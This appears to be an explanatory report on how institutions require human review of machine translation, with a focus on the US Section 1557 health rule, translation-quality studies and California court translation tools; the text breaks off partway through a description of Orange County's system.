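# When institutions require a person to approve AI output: evidence from machine translation

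## Machine translation, post-editing and what a sign-off is

Machine translation is the translation of text by software. The term covers dedicated systems such as DeepL and Google Translate as well as general language models such as ChatGPT. The line between the two is fading. The field has almost fully moved to language models, according to *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere. Hospitals, courts and government agencies use machine translation because they serve people in far more languages than their staff can write. Many of them require a named or qualified person to review and approve the output before it is released. This requirement is called a human sign-off, and its effect depends on what the person does between receiving the text and signing it.

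In an invented example, a hospital tells patients before surgery, "Hold your blood thinner for three days before the procedure." In clinical English, to hold a drug is to stop taking it. Software that gives the verb its everyday sense could produce "Mantenga su anticoagulante durante los tres días previos al procedimiento." The Spanish is grammatical and reads naturally, but a patient who follows it will keep taking the drug and arrive for surgery at risk of bleeding. A reviewer who checks only the Spanish has no reason to question it. To notice the error, the reviewer must compare the Spanish with the English and know the clinical sense of "hold". Changing "mantenga" to "suspenda" corrects the sentence. Translators call this a critical error because it changes the meaning in a way that could cause harm, as could a lost negation or a wrong dose or date.

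Some mistranslations are easier to spot. Victoria Livingstone, who used to do quality control on Spanish and English translations, describes one in an account quoted in *More on AI Translation*, on the blog languagehat (2025). A client's document mentioned "HIP's asthma program", where HIP stood for Health Insurance Plan, and Google Translate turned it into "asma de la cadera", asthma of the hip. She found that ChatGPT now gets the phrase right. The old translation was grammatical, but any Spanish speaker would have noticed the error without seeing the English. Older systems left plenty of clues that showed a reader where to look. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the report on a yearly contest between translation systems, describes faulty word endings and agreement as typical of the statistical systems that came before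 today's neural ones. When the output is fluent, the only evidence of an error is a mismatch between two texts, and a person who reads just one of them cannot see it.

Automatic quality measures can also overrate fluent text. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which several models had to translate a scrap of English film dialogue into Kazakh. One model returned fluent Russian, and three automatic measures all gave it the best score of any candidate.

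### Four acts that go by the name of review

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation against the source text. Light post-editing aims for a usable text, so the post-editor fixes whatever would mislead or confuse the reader and leaves clumsy phrasing alone. Full post-editing aims for the quality of human translation, so the post-editor also attends to terminology, register and style. Both should catch "mantenga", since a text that reverses a medical instruction isn't usable. In principle, both involve comparing the translation with the source, and they differ in how much the post-editor rewrites.

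Bilingual review without rewriting is a different job, in which the reviewer reads the source and translation side by side and then passes the text, rejects it or sends it back with queries. F2575-23, the 2023 translation standard from the American standards body ASTM International, has two labels that separate texts by whether this comparison took place. A "bilingually reviewed translation" is one that a person who knows both languages has checked against the source. An "unedited machine translation" is software output that nobody has corrected. Neither label measures quality, since raw output may happen to be flawless and a reviewed text may still contain an error that the reviewer missed.

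Certification is a signed statement that a translation is complete and accurate. Countries and authorities differ on who may sign and what exactly the signer must attest. The statement covers the finished text and need not record how the signer arrived at it, so a signer can use the same wording after translating from scratch, carefully post-editing machine output or skimming the translated text. An institution that asks for "human review" without further detail might receive any of these.

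A reviewer's knowledge matters as well as the procedure. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, gave machine-translated abstracts about language technology to two groups: 16 experts in the subject, and four people from translation and linguistics. Everyone was asked to make the French fit for publication in a journal. The edited texts differed significantly between the groups, above all in accuracy of terminology and in fluency. With only four people in the translation group, the experiment is too small to settle who should do the work, but it suggests that qualified reviewers are not interchangeable. In the blood-thinner sentence, an excellent translator who has never worked in a hospital might translate "hold" just as the software did.

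### The international standard for post-editing

The main international standard is ISO 18587, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2017 and which is still in its first edition. It covers full, human post-editing of machine translation output and the competences of post-editors, and is intended for translation companies, their clients and post-editors (ISO, 2017). It does not cover much of what institutions do, such as light post-editing or having an employee read a machine translation and approve it unchanged.

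A replacement is under way. DIN, the German standards body, put the draft out for public comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026, under a new title that replaces "machine translation output" with "non-human translation output" (DIN, 2026). According to DIN's project page, the draft's scope no longer includes the word "full". This makes some room for light post-editing, but DIN's contents list places it in an annex marked informative, which in a standard means guidance and not a requirement. The list also has clauses on the qualifications and competences of post-editors, on whether a text is suitable for the process, and on post-editing, revision and final verification as separate steps. In ISO 17100, the general standard for translation services, revision means that a second person checks the translation against the source.

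ATC's *ISO Blog 18587 Machine translation post editing*, from a British association of translation companies, explains that the revised standard follows the structure of ISO 17100 because the process and the resulting quality should be similar whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft. That aim is demanding, and it conflicts with the usual reason for buying post-editing, which is that it costs less. The suitability clause may matter more in practice, because it requires a project manager to consider whether the text should be machine translated at all.

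### How good the translations are

The contest mentioned above, called WMT after its host conference, is the best regular source on quality. Annotators who know both languages mark the errors in each translation as minor or major, then give it a score from 0 to 100. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and in 10 of those it equalled or beat the human translation. The human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that had one. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the professionals who wrote the human translations did not necessarily give them the checking that a sworn translation receives, which matters for courts.

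Results varied enormously by language. The scores below are for translation out of English in 2025.

| Into | Best machine system | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

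Comparing scores within a row of this table is safer than comparing them between rows, because different people judged each language. Kocmi and colleagues call machine translation into Maasai largely unusable, and systems often produced Swahili instead. But the human translation scored no better, and the Maasai annotators barely agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.17), so part of the Maasai figure reflects the judging. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian annotations found that the annotators, whose whole task was to find mistakes, had left non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors.

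The choice of product matters about as much as the choice of language. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.6 for translation into Icelandic, GPT-4.1 scored 68.0 and Claude 4 scored 47.8. For Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 scored higher than Gemini, 77.0 to 60.6, and several systems scored below 5. A common failing was writing Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but an agency that approves "machine translation" in general is still approving a very wide range of quality.

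Kanojia and colleagues, who had their own entry in the 2026 contest, recomputed its results from the public data. Human translation from scratch came first among 44 systems. Human post-editing came second if every document counts equally, and eighth, behind six machine entries, if every segment does. (A segment is the stretch of text that annotators score at one time. A spoken recording is a single segment, while a software document can have 37.) Both rankings are imperfect comparisons, because human versions existed for only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis and the systems were not all scored on the same texts. Still, a person's corrections did not guarantee a better text than the best software produced alone. Annotators also marked about one major error for every three segments, in the post-edited texts and the from-scratch translations alike.

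Scores varied widely by type of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots. The machine translations that Kanojia and colleagues entered scored 86.8 on software text and 82.6 on news, but 68.5 on social media posts and 63.2 on speech. Nearly 30% of their spoken segments scored below 50, compared with under 6% of their software segments. Speech was also the hardest to translate in the 2025 contest, probably because the automatic transcripts already contained errors. A typed discharge sheet is therefore a much better candidate for machine translation than a recorded interview.

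Neither year's contest tested discharge sheets or court orders, though. In 2025 the organisers chose kinds of text that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, and for three of those kinds they picked harder-than-average documents. The scores could therefore understate or overstate how well the same systems translate a hospital's paperwork. Legal and medical texts also depend on fixed terms. In Cohere's tests of whether a system keeps to a glossary, its model scored 89.7, DeepL's newest system 47.8 and Google Translate 38.1. A company's tests of its own product call for some caution, but the gap is wide, and a general quality score would not show it.

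The contest's scale is also limited for this purpose because "major" is a judgement about translation quality, and annotators do not record what would happen to someone who relied on the text. Minder and colleagues use a finer scale, with penalties of 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, but "critical" there means that the content is completely false or unusable. One wrong verb in an otherwise perfect page of instructions could receive a modest penalty on either scale.

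### Why careful people miss errors

Psychologists have names for three ways in which checking fails, and all three bear on someone who reads machine translations for a living.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, and so to miss its errors or follow them. A post-editor who has come to trust the software may read the Spanish translation first, find it sensible, and only glance at the English source.

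The vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they monitor for them, so a reviewer checks page forty less well than page two.

The prevalence effect is the tendency of searchers to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Unlike the vigilance decrement, with which it is easily confused, it does not depend on fatigue, so it also affects a rested reviewer on the first page.

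Because of the prevalence effect, better translation software can reduce both the number of errors that reach the public and the share of errors that a reviewer catches. *North Small Translate* reports that Cohere's model, after an early stage of training, already translated more than 90% of its training documents without a major error, though most of these were easy texts. A reviewer who received a similar share of faulty translations would read about nine sound documents for every one with a serious fault, and would probably be worse at spotting that fault than a colleague who meets one on every page. The size of this effect among professional translators would have to be measured.

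### Five questions for any sign-off rule

Institutions have written very different rules under the same heading of human review. Five questions make them comparable.

- What triggers review? A rule may apply to every machine translation or only to certain documents, and whatever falls outside it goes out raw.
- Who may review? The answer might be a certified translator, a bilingual employee or a subject expert. As the blood-thinner example suggests, each of them is likely to miss different things.
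- What must the reviewer do? Comparing every sentence with the source is slow, expensive work. If the rule asks only for "review", a busy person can satisfy it by reading the translation alone.
- What does the signature commit the signer to? It may attest that the text is accurate, or only that someone looked at it. It also matters whether the signer answers for an error that comes to light later.
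- Does anyone measure the result? A file of signed approvals proves that people signed. To find out what got past them, somebody has to recheck a sample of approved translations against the source, or plant known errors and count how many survive.

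## The US health rule on reviewing machine translation

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. National origin covers language, because a hospital that deals with everyone in English shuts out many people from other countries. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) therefore requires "reasonable steps" to give people with limited English proficiency meaningful access to care. Legally, these are people who do not speak English as their primary language and have a limited ability to read, speak, write or understand it. The United States has more than 25.6 million of them, according to *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), a guide from the National Health Law Program, an advocacy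 group. The duty applies to virtually every organisation in American health care, including hospitals, clinics, nursing homes, insurers and state agencies.

Since July 2024 the regulations have included a clause on machine translation, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3). The eCFR is the government's running online edition of its regulations. Under the clause, as it appears in the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, an organisation that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result in any of three cases:

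- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English proficiency.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Any one of these conditions is enough to require review, and most of what a hospital gives a patient would meet two or three. The first is close to circular, because hospitals translate documents to give people access. A hospital that wants to skip review therefore has to argue that the document wasn't critical to that access. A notice about parking or visiting hours might be exempt. For texts that don't need review, HHS recommends, but does not require, warning patients that the translation may contain errors.

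Staff can apply all three triggers without knowing the other language, for example in a clinic where nobody reads Vietnamese, because the triggers depend only on the English text and its purpose. But the third trigger works only if someone notices that the English is technical, and a nurse who writes "hold your blood thinner" several times a shift may not think of "hold" as a technical word. The second trigger would still apply to that sentence, because accuracy is essential in an instruction about blood thinners.

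HHS made it less clear when machine translation must be reviewed in a 2024 letter to health organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*. The letter lists review as unnecessary if the text isn't critical, accuracy isn't essential, or the language isn't complex. Read literally, the "or" would exempt a consent form written in plain English. The regulation does not allow that reading, and the letter is not binding.

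### Who may review, and what reviewing means

Under HHS's definition, a qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in written English and at least one other written language. An employee's own claim to be fluent is not enough. The translator must also be able to translate effectively, accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary the text needs, without adding or omitting anything or changing the tone. Finally, they must follow the profession's accepted ethics, including confidentiality.

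None of this mentions a licence or an exam. Commenters on an earlier version of the regulations asked HHS to require licences or national certification for interpreters, who work with speech, but HHS refused. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2016) explains that HHS did not want to shrink the supply of interpreters, that the certifying bodies could change their standards, and that a certified interpreter might be years out of practice. The definition of a translator likewise describes abilities, and it is up to the hospital to find out whether a person has them.

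The definition describes the abilities of someone who translates, but under the clause that person reviews a translation. Finding a wrong verb in fluent Spanish is a different task from writing the right one, and the definition includes no test of it. The clause also doesn't define "reviewed". In 2016 HHS expected the translator to review the text for accuracy and edit it as needed. The 2024 clause contains only "reviewed", and HHS's letter also uses "checked" and "proofread", apparently for the same act. Under the clause's wording, a translator could review the text by comparing every sentence with the English or by reading only the Spanish. A hospital that relied on the second kind of review could still violate the rule, because a separate paragraph requires language assistance to be accurate and timely. But it would probably learn this only after an error had reached a patient.

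Section 92.201 also does not require a signature, a record of who reviewed a text or a later recheck. The letter lists regular monitoring of how well language services work as one of five steps organisations "may consider".

### From commentary to regulation

The Justice and Education departments took a similar position before the clause existed, in a January 2015 letter to schools about parents with limited English. Later that year, commenters asked HHS to ban automated translation in health care. HHS declined in 2016, saying that a ban might stifle innovation in a fast-moving field and that translators already use software such as translation memory, which stores phrases they have translated before. But a hospital that relied solely on automated translation would meet its obligations only if a qualified translator reviewed and edited the output. HHS described machine translation at the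 time as using statistical techniques to substitute words, a description that fits none of the systems in use today.

HHS put that expectation in the preamble, the official commentary that accompanies a regulation, and not in the regulation itself. It did add a definition of a qualified translator to the regulation, after commenters pointed out that bilingual people, and even trained interpreters, may not be able to translate a document.

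HHS loosened the language rules in 2020, during the first Trump administration. The 2016 version had required reasonable steps for "each" person with limited English proficiency. The 2020 version dropped that word and had HHS weigh four factors instead: how many such people an organisation serves, how often it meets them, how important the service is, and what resources are available. A clinic in Chinatown and other plaintiffs sued, arguing that only a "generalized duty" remained. The Biden administration's 2022 proposal restored the 2016 definitions, including the one for qualified translators, and added a definition of machine translation, as the National Health Law Program's *How the Proposed Changes to Section 1557 Affect Individuals* explains. The proposal also contained the clause on review.

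HHS acknowledged in the proposal that machine translation had become more accurate, but cited three kinds of evidence that it was still not good enough. The first was a 2018 systematic review by Kristin Dew and colleagues, in which every study had found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". The second was recent research on Google Translate, including a test on emergency department instructions discussed below. The third came from the pandemic, when several states and territories received complaints from people who could not sign up for a vaccine on machine-translated websites or found the translations confusing. Of the three, this was the closest to a trial of machine translation on the public. All this evidence predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

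HHS received 85,280 comments on the whole proposal, most of them about other matters. Those on machine translation, which HHS summarises in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), disagreed. Some people wanted a qualified translator to check every machine translation, and hospitals to tell patients when they had used one. One commenter described a state health department's website where "the vaccine is not required" was translated into Spanish as "the vaccine is not necessary", the same kind of error as in the blood-thinner sentence.

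Others argued that the clause was too strict because it left no room for better technology, and that it needed an exception for emergencies. Insurers and some care providers added that machine translation was a viable way to save money. HHS replied that the technology "still carries significant potential for error", but cited no study at that point. It said the clause struck the right balance between convenience and risk.

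The rule's commentary, but not its text, allows some flexibility in emergencies. If an ambulance technician must treat someone urgently and no other language help is available, it may be reasonable to use machine translation while somebody finds an interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. By then the patient has already acted on it, so the check helps only if someone can still reach the patient with a correction. A spoken exchange can be checked only if the device kept a transcript.

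The complaint about future technology is stronger now than it was in 2024. Whether a text needs review depends only on the text, so a hospital has the same duty however good its software is. The clause doesn't require a second reader when a qualified translator works from scratch. In the 2025 WMT contest, the best machine system outscored the human translation for several languages. Those were general texts, and a clinic has good reason to want a person who can answer for the result. But the clause uses a draft's origin as a proxy for its risk, and that proxy becomes less reliable as the software improves.

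### Whether the clause is still in force

On 20 July 2026, the clause was still in the federal code with its three triggers. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck out only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination, from which the language duties derive. The March 2025 executive order that made English the official language of the United States did not affect hospitals' duties because, as Youdelman and de Kervor explain, it applies only to federal agencies.

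HHS's removal of "disparate impact" from its Title VI regulations in July 2026 could matter more. The regulations now cover only intentional discrimination, not practices that merely have a discriminatory effect. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme with federal funding, and Section 1557 adopts Title VI's protected grounds and means of enforcement. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, HHS made the change without inviting public comment, and it took effect immediately.

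HHS's announcement mentions neither Section 1557 nor language access, and the machine translation clause belongs to a separate set of regulations, so the clause still appears to bind hospitals. But if HHS or a court applied the new reading of Title VI to Section 1557, the clause could lose much of its force without any change to its wording, because a hospital that hands out a bad translation rarely intends to discriminate.

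It is unclear whether HHS has ever enforced the clause. The department still pursues hospitals over communication with patients. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital about a deaf patient in its emergency department, though that case concerned disability rather than translation. A breach of the translation clause would be much harder for a patient to notice than being refused an interpreter, because a patient who receives fluent but wrong instructions doesn't know that they are wrong, that software wrote them, or that a translator should have looked at them. The clause also requires no record of the review, so an investigator who received a complaint might find little to inspect.

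### How accurate machine-translated instructions are

Researchers have tested machine translation on emergency department discharge instructions, which are the kind of text the clause covers. Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate in 2019, and Taira and colleagues tested it in 2021, in the study that HHS cited. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of translations that each study found accurate.

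| Language | Khoong and colleagues, 2019 | Taira and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92% | 94% |
| Tagalog | not reported | 90% |
| Korean | not reported | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 81% | 81.7% |
| Farsi | not reported | 67.5% |
| Armenian | not reported | 55% |

The 2019 accuracy figures are for single sentences, but a patient needs the whole page to be accurate. If each sentence in a six-sentence note has a 92% chance of being accurate, and errors are independent, the whole note has about a 61% chance of being accurate. At 81% per sentence, that chance drops to 28%. Many inaccurate sentences are harmless, so these are not rates of injury. The figures also come from software that is at least five years old.

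Wu and colleagues ran a more recent test at an academic medical centre. An emergency doctor wrote four sets of instructions based on real ones, for abdominal pain, chest pain, a wrist fracture and vaginal bleeding in pregnancy. Each had five to seven sentences, with reading levels ranging from US sixth to ninth grade. The researchers used the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional medical translator for each language scored the translations against the English without knowing which tool had produced each one.

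On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50, differences that were not statistically significant. The only significant gap between tools was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19. Copilot and Google Translate produced five potentially harmful errors between them, in Albanian and Portuguese, while ChatGPT-4 produced none.

Finding no harmful translations is encouraging, but only 12 were checked. Even if each had been an independent trial, zero out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate as high as one in five. Only one translator read each language, so any harmful error that person missed was not counted. This matters more when the output is more fluent. Wu and colleagues also had no human translations scored in the same way, so it is unclear whether 3.79 is worse than the hospital's own translators would usually score.

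The harmful errors involved explanations of the diagnosis or test results, and abbreviations that the software mistranslated or left unexplained. An abbreviation that an Albanian-speaking patient can't understand would probably confuse an English-speaking patient too. Hospitals could reduce this risk by having doctors write out abbreviations before translation.

Other studies that Wu and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one, ChatGPT and Google Translate translated standard children's discharge instructions into Portuguese about as well as professional translators. In another, on children's surgery, ChatGPT made an unacceptable number of errors in Vietnamese, the language in which Wu and colleagues found no harmful errors from any tool. A hospital therefore can't assume that a good result in one language, or on one kind of text, will hold for another. Newer models have since replaced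 the tools in all these studies and would probably do better, though the WMT results still show wide gaps between languages.

Wu and colleagues conclude that human oversight remains necessary. Their experiment supports the claim that some tools make dangerous mistakes. But their argument also assumes that a translator who reviews such texts as part of a normal working day would find those mistakes, which the experiment did not test.

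### A leaflet, and a note at 2 a.m.

How well the clause works depends heavily on the document. A printed leaflet on looking after a plaster cast is an easy case. The hospital might not need to translate it, because HHS's 2022 proposal gave the example of a generic brochure that an interpreter could read aloud to the patient. If the hospital does want a printed translation, it can start from a machine translation, but a qualified translator must review it because accuracy is essential for the leaflet's warnings, such as those about numb or swollen fingers.

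If the translator spends two hours comparing the leaflet with the English and asking the author about unclear passages, and the hospital then hands out 500 copies, the review takes only about 15 seconds per patient. Nobody is waiting, so the translator has time to do the job properly, and an uncorrected mistake would have reached 500 people. For texts like this, the clause requires what a sensible hospital would do anyway.

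Suppose an emergency department is ready to send home a patient with chest pain at 2 a.m. The doctor types a short note for this patient alone, saying that the tests were negative and that the patient should see their own doctor within 48 hours and come back if "SOB" (shortness of breath) gets worse. Software can translate the note into Vietnamese in seconds. The note meets all three triggers, but none of the hospital's translators are available at that hour.

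The people available at that hour may not be allowed to approve the translation. The doctor can't read Vietnamese, so can't check it the way a colleague could check an AI-drafted message in English. A bilingual nurse is allowed to explain the instructions in person if the hospital has established that the nurse's Vietnamese is good enough, but HHS said in 2016 that qualified bilingual staff are not necessarily qualified translators. Similarly, a telephone interpreter is allowed to read the English note aloud in Vietnamese but might not be qualified to approve a written version.

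HHS's allowance for emergencies doesn't fit the case well either. It covers urgent treatment when no other language help is available, but this patient is well enough to leave and may have an interpreter on the line. One commenter raised the example of a small rural provider that needs an interpreter at midnight on a Saturday. HHS answered that it could consider location and time of day when judging whether a provider had taken reasonable steps. However, "reasonable steps" is the standard for the general duty of access, and the clause on machine translation uses "must" without that qualification.

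### When required review means no translation

The legally safest course for the hospital may then be to explain the note through an interpreter and send the patient home with only the English version. HHS would judge that decision case by case under a flexible standard, whereas giving the patient the unreviewed Vietnamese translation would violate a fixed requirement. A rule meant to protect patients from bad translations can therefore leave them without a written translation.

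Some evidence suggests that patients often do go without translations. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. Hospitals may have lacked translators, money or interest, and the rate could well have been low before 2024, so the figure does not show that the review requirement is to blame. But a requirement to review translations can protect few patients if most never receive a translation.

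Youdelman and de Kervor write that hospitals must include a notice with discharge papers, in English and at least 15 other languages, saying that free language help is available. A patient with chest pain might therefore go home with a notice in Vietnamese about the right to language help, but with instructions in English about when to come back.

Patients who can't read the English page can also translate it with a phone app. The clause applies to the hospital and not the patient, so this translation gets no review, and the hospital has no say in which tool produces it. If this is what usually happens, patients whose hospital withholds its machine translation still read one, but without anyone having chosen a good tool or spelled out the abbreviations first.

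There are serious arguments for requiring review even when no translator is available. A patient who can't read a page knows it and may call the hospital or ask a relative, but a patient whose page wrongly says to keep taking the blood thinner has no reason to ask anyone. A translation on hospital paper also carries more authority than one from a phone app. And if hospitals could use raw output whenever no translator was available, some would stop paying for translators, which would make translators unavailable more often.

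The cost argument is less one-sided than the insurers' comments to HHS implied. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a 2017 study in which easier access to interpreters in hospital reduced readmissions, with an estimated net saving of $161,404 a month per hospital. They also cite 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 that involved serious language barriers and cost over $5 million in damages, settlements and legal fees. In 32 of them, the providers had not used competent interpreters. Both findings are about interpreters, so they support having a qualified interpreter available by telephone at night more directly than they support having a person review written translations. Still, hospitals mostly pay for language help out of their own budgets, because Medicare and most private insurers do not reimburse it. Any savings may go to someone else.

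On this evidence, the objection is strong for the note but weak for the leaflet, because reviewing the leaflet costs little and nobody goes without one in the meantime. HHS's guidance on emergencies already outlines a better arrangement for the note. The hospital would give the patient the machine translation at once, with a warning in the patient's own language that no translator has checked it. An interpreter would go through the main points by phone. A qualified translator would check the text the next morning, and someone would call the patient if it contained a serious error. HHS would have to extend its emergency allowance to cover ordinary discharges at night, and it might reasonably do so for Spanish before Armenian.

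The next-morning check would also show how often raw translations in each language contained an error that justified a call. Hospitals need this information to decide when review is worth waiting for, but the current clause does not require anyone to collect it.

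## US state courts translating their own forms and orders

The hospital clause does not bind courts, but federal guidance urges state courts to have a translator check machine output. Each court must work out how that applies to a sign, a blank form or a judge's order. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that does research for these courts, offers more detailed advice in its guide, *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025). The guide sorts uses by where an exchange takes place and what it is about.

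Spulak rules out machine translation in the courtroom, where a court must use a qualified court interpreter. A court may use it to draft translations of forms, legal instructions and transcripts if a professional legal translator reviews the draft. Staff may rely on machine translation alone only in brief exchanges outside the courtroom that convey no legal information, such as giving directions, referring someone to another service, or asking enough questions to find out what help the person needs.

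Even then, Spulak wants staff to turn to a bilingual colleague or an interpreter whenever possible. Before talking through the software, a visitor should read a professionally translated explanation of its limits and agree to use it. The court should also have a complaints procedure and keep a record of the software's input and output, because nobody could judge a complaint about a conversation at a counter without that record.

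The evidence behind this sorting is thin, as Spulak acknowledges. The guide relies on the 2021 test of emergency department instructions and on a study of legal documents that ChatGPT translated into Arabic, which found imprecise terms and long sentences that left legal responsibilities unclear. Spulak therefore advises courts to keep re-evaluating which uses are appropriate. Richard Susskind, technology adviser to England's most senior judge until 2023, gave similar advice in November 2024, recorded in the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Interpreting and Translation Services in the Courts* (2024). He did not expect AI to transform court translation within two or three years, but expected generative AI to be "pretty problem-free by 2030", and recommended moving at a modest pace until then. His forecast does not address who should check translations, but it shows why a court might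 put a review date on any list of permitted uses.

### When a simple question becomes a legal one

Spulak is comfortable with software answering "Where is the bathroom?" but not "Where do I file this?" Both are requests for directions, but someone who goes to the wrong filing counter may suffer legal consequences. A simple conversation can also become more complicated, as when a person who asks the way to a courtroom goes on to ask whether they have to attend. Spulak wants courts to write down criteria for when an exchange has stopped being simple and to train staff to notice the change, but the guide does not supply any criteria.

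It is hard for a clerk to recognize a legal matter when the clerk has only the software's translation of what the person said. If the software omits or mistranslates the one word that makes the matter legal, the clerk has no sign that it is.

From about 2020 to April 2026, at least 32 county courts in California used an app called CA Court Translator at counters and self-help centres. The app transcribed speech and translated it, and nobody checked the translation before the other person read it. In June 2025 the NCSC described the app as a last resort for short, simple exchanges, similar to the use Spulak allows. Legal aid groups obtained transcripts through public records requests, and California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026) reports what they found.

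In one exchange, a Spanish speaker wanted the final paperwork from a DUI (driving under the influence) case. The app mistook "DUI" for "DIU", the Spanish abbreviation for an intrauterine device, and gave the clerk the translation "I have an IUD". The clerk asked which paperwork the person meant, got another garbled answer, and eventually said that the court had no case for them.

Another person typed "diguay", a phonetic spelling of "DUI", to explain why they couldn't get a driving licence for another three months. The app left the word untranslated, and the clerk, unaware of the DUI, told the person to bring in the licence by a certain date. The app also got the date wrong. Its English text was "by 1:17 this date", and the Spanish gave 1:17 as a time of day. The clerk had probably said "one seventeen", meaning 17 January, since the exchange took place around December 2021.

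A translator who compared that Spanish with the English text would have found the translation faithful, because the mistake was already in the English. The same is true of a clerk's message to someone facing a $700 fine, which explained a form for asking a judge to lower the amount. The app transcribed part of the message as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and translated that literally into Spanish. To catch such errors in translated speech, a reviewer needs the recording as well as the text.

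The advocates chose these examples to make a case and do not say how many exchanges went well, so the transcripts cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The courts could not have calculated one either because, according to the NCSC's presentation, someone reviewed some of the Spanish exchanges but nobody reviewed those in other languages. In one transcript, a Punjabi speaker's "I do not have so much money" became "I have so much money", a dangerous mistake in a place where people ask for lower fines.

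*Plan to expand AI translation at courthouses halted after advocates find fault* (Sleap, 2026) reports that San Diego's civil office used the app only about once a month because clerks preferred a telephone translation service. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, still invited bids for a "next-generation voice translator". In October 2026, after courts had used the app for nearly six years, the council cancelled plans for a statewide rollout, saying that the service must first be reviewed for accuracy and efficiency.

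### A survey, and the wrong kind of court

The NCSC had asked state officials in charge of language access whether their courts used machine translation. Eleven states responded, and only one used it in any form. That state used it to produce live English captions of English speech for people who were hard of hearing or had attention deficit disorder, so none of the eleven was using software to translate between languages.

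The survey probably missed a good deal. California's counter app was in use when Spulak's guide came out, and Orange County was already testing its own system. Either California did not respond or its official did not count these projects. County courts can adopt a tool without the state office treating it as policy, and a clerk can open Google Translate without anyone approving it. California Rural Legal Assistance reports that staff in Yuba County gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence an English application for a restraining order and told her to complete it with Google Translate.

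Spulak also mentions, in a footnote, a court pilot observed by NCSC staff in which the software routinely translated "court" as a sports court. This confused both the public and the court's staff, who did not speak the other language and so did not understand what the problem was.

Unlike the blood-thinner error, this one was obvious to anyone who could read the output, but the only people reading it were members of the public who had come for help. A court can find a mistake like this without having a translator approve every message. One bilingual person reading a dozen outputs would probably have found it on the first day, and users might have reported it just as quickly if they had been given a complaint form in their own language.

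### Blank forms get three readers

The Judicial Council of California's *Translation Protocol* (2024), by contrast, allows a machine draft of a statewide form only if a qualified translator then "carefully and fully reviews and edits" it. Before translation, staff put the English into plain language, remove abbreviations and idioms, and aim for a fifth-grade reading level in instructions. An editor following these rules would have caught both "SOB" and "hold your blood thinner".

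The translator should preferably be certified by the American Translators Association and specialise in legal work. The Council warns that a certified court interpreter may not be qualified to translate documents. A second, independent translator with the same qualifications then reviews the text. The protocol defines reviewing as comparing the source with the translation and making corrections, a definition the hospital clause lacks. A bilingual lawyer then checks whether the translation preserves the legal concepts, because translators may miss distinctions that change the meaning of a form. The Council's records should name the translator, the reviewer and any legal reviewer.

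As with the hospital's leaflet, the Council can afford three qualified readers because so many people use the same form. The protocol does not require the Council to count each reader's corrections, so it is unclear whether the lawyer finds many errors that the second translator missed. As an exception, the protocol allows raw machine translation on the Council's website, with a warning, in languages that the translators do not cover.

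The protocol applies in full to forms such as a summons, but not to documents written for an individual case, such as a judge's order for one family. The Council isn't involved in those documents, so county courts have to decide how to translate them. Orange County's attempt is the best documented.

### Orange County's system

Orange County Superior Court, south of Los Angeles, found that commercial tools handled court terminology badly and decided to build its own system. It received approval for a trial in May 2024 and named the system the Court Application for Translation (CAT). It began with Spanish and Vietnamese, the county's two most common languages after English. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts* and Runyon, in *AI in court translation*, describe how the court developed it:

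1. Staff trained the system on legal glossaries and on the court's own forms and notices in Spanish and Vietnamese.
2. The system translated educational materials and video scripts, behind the court's firewall.
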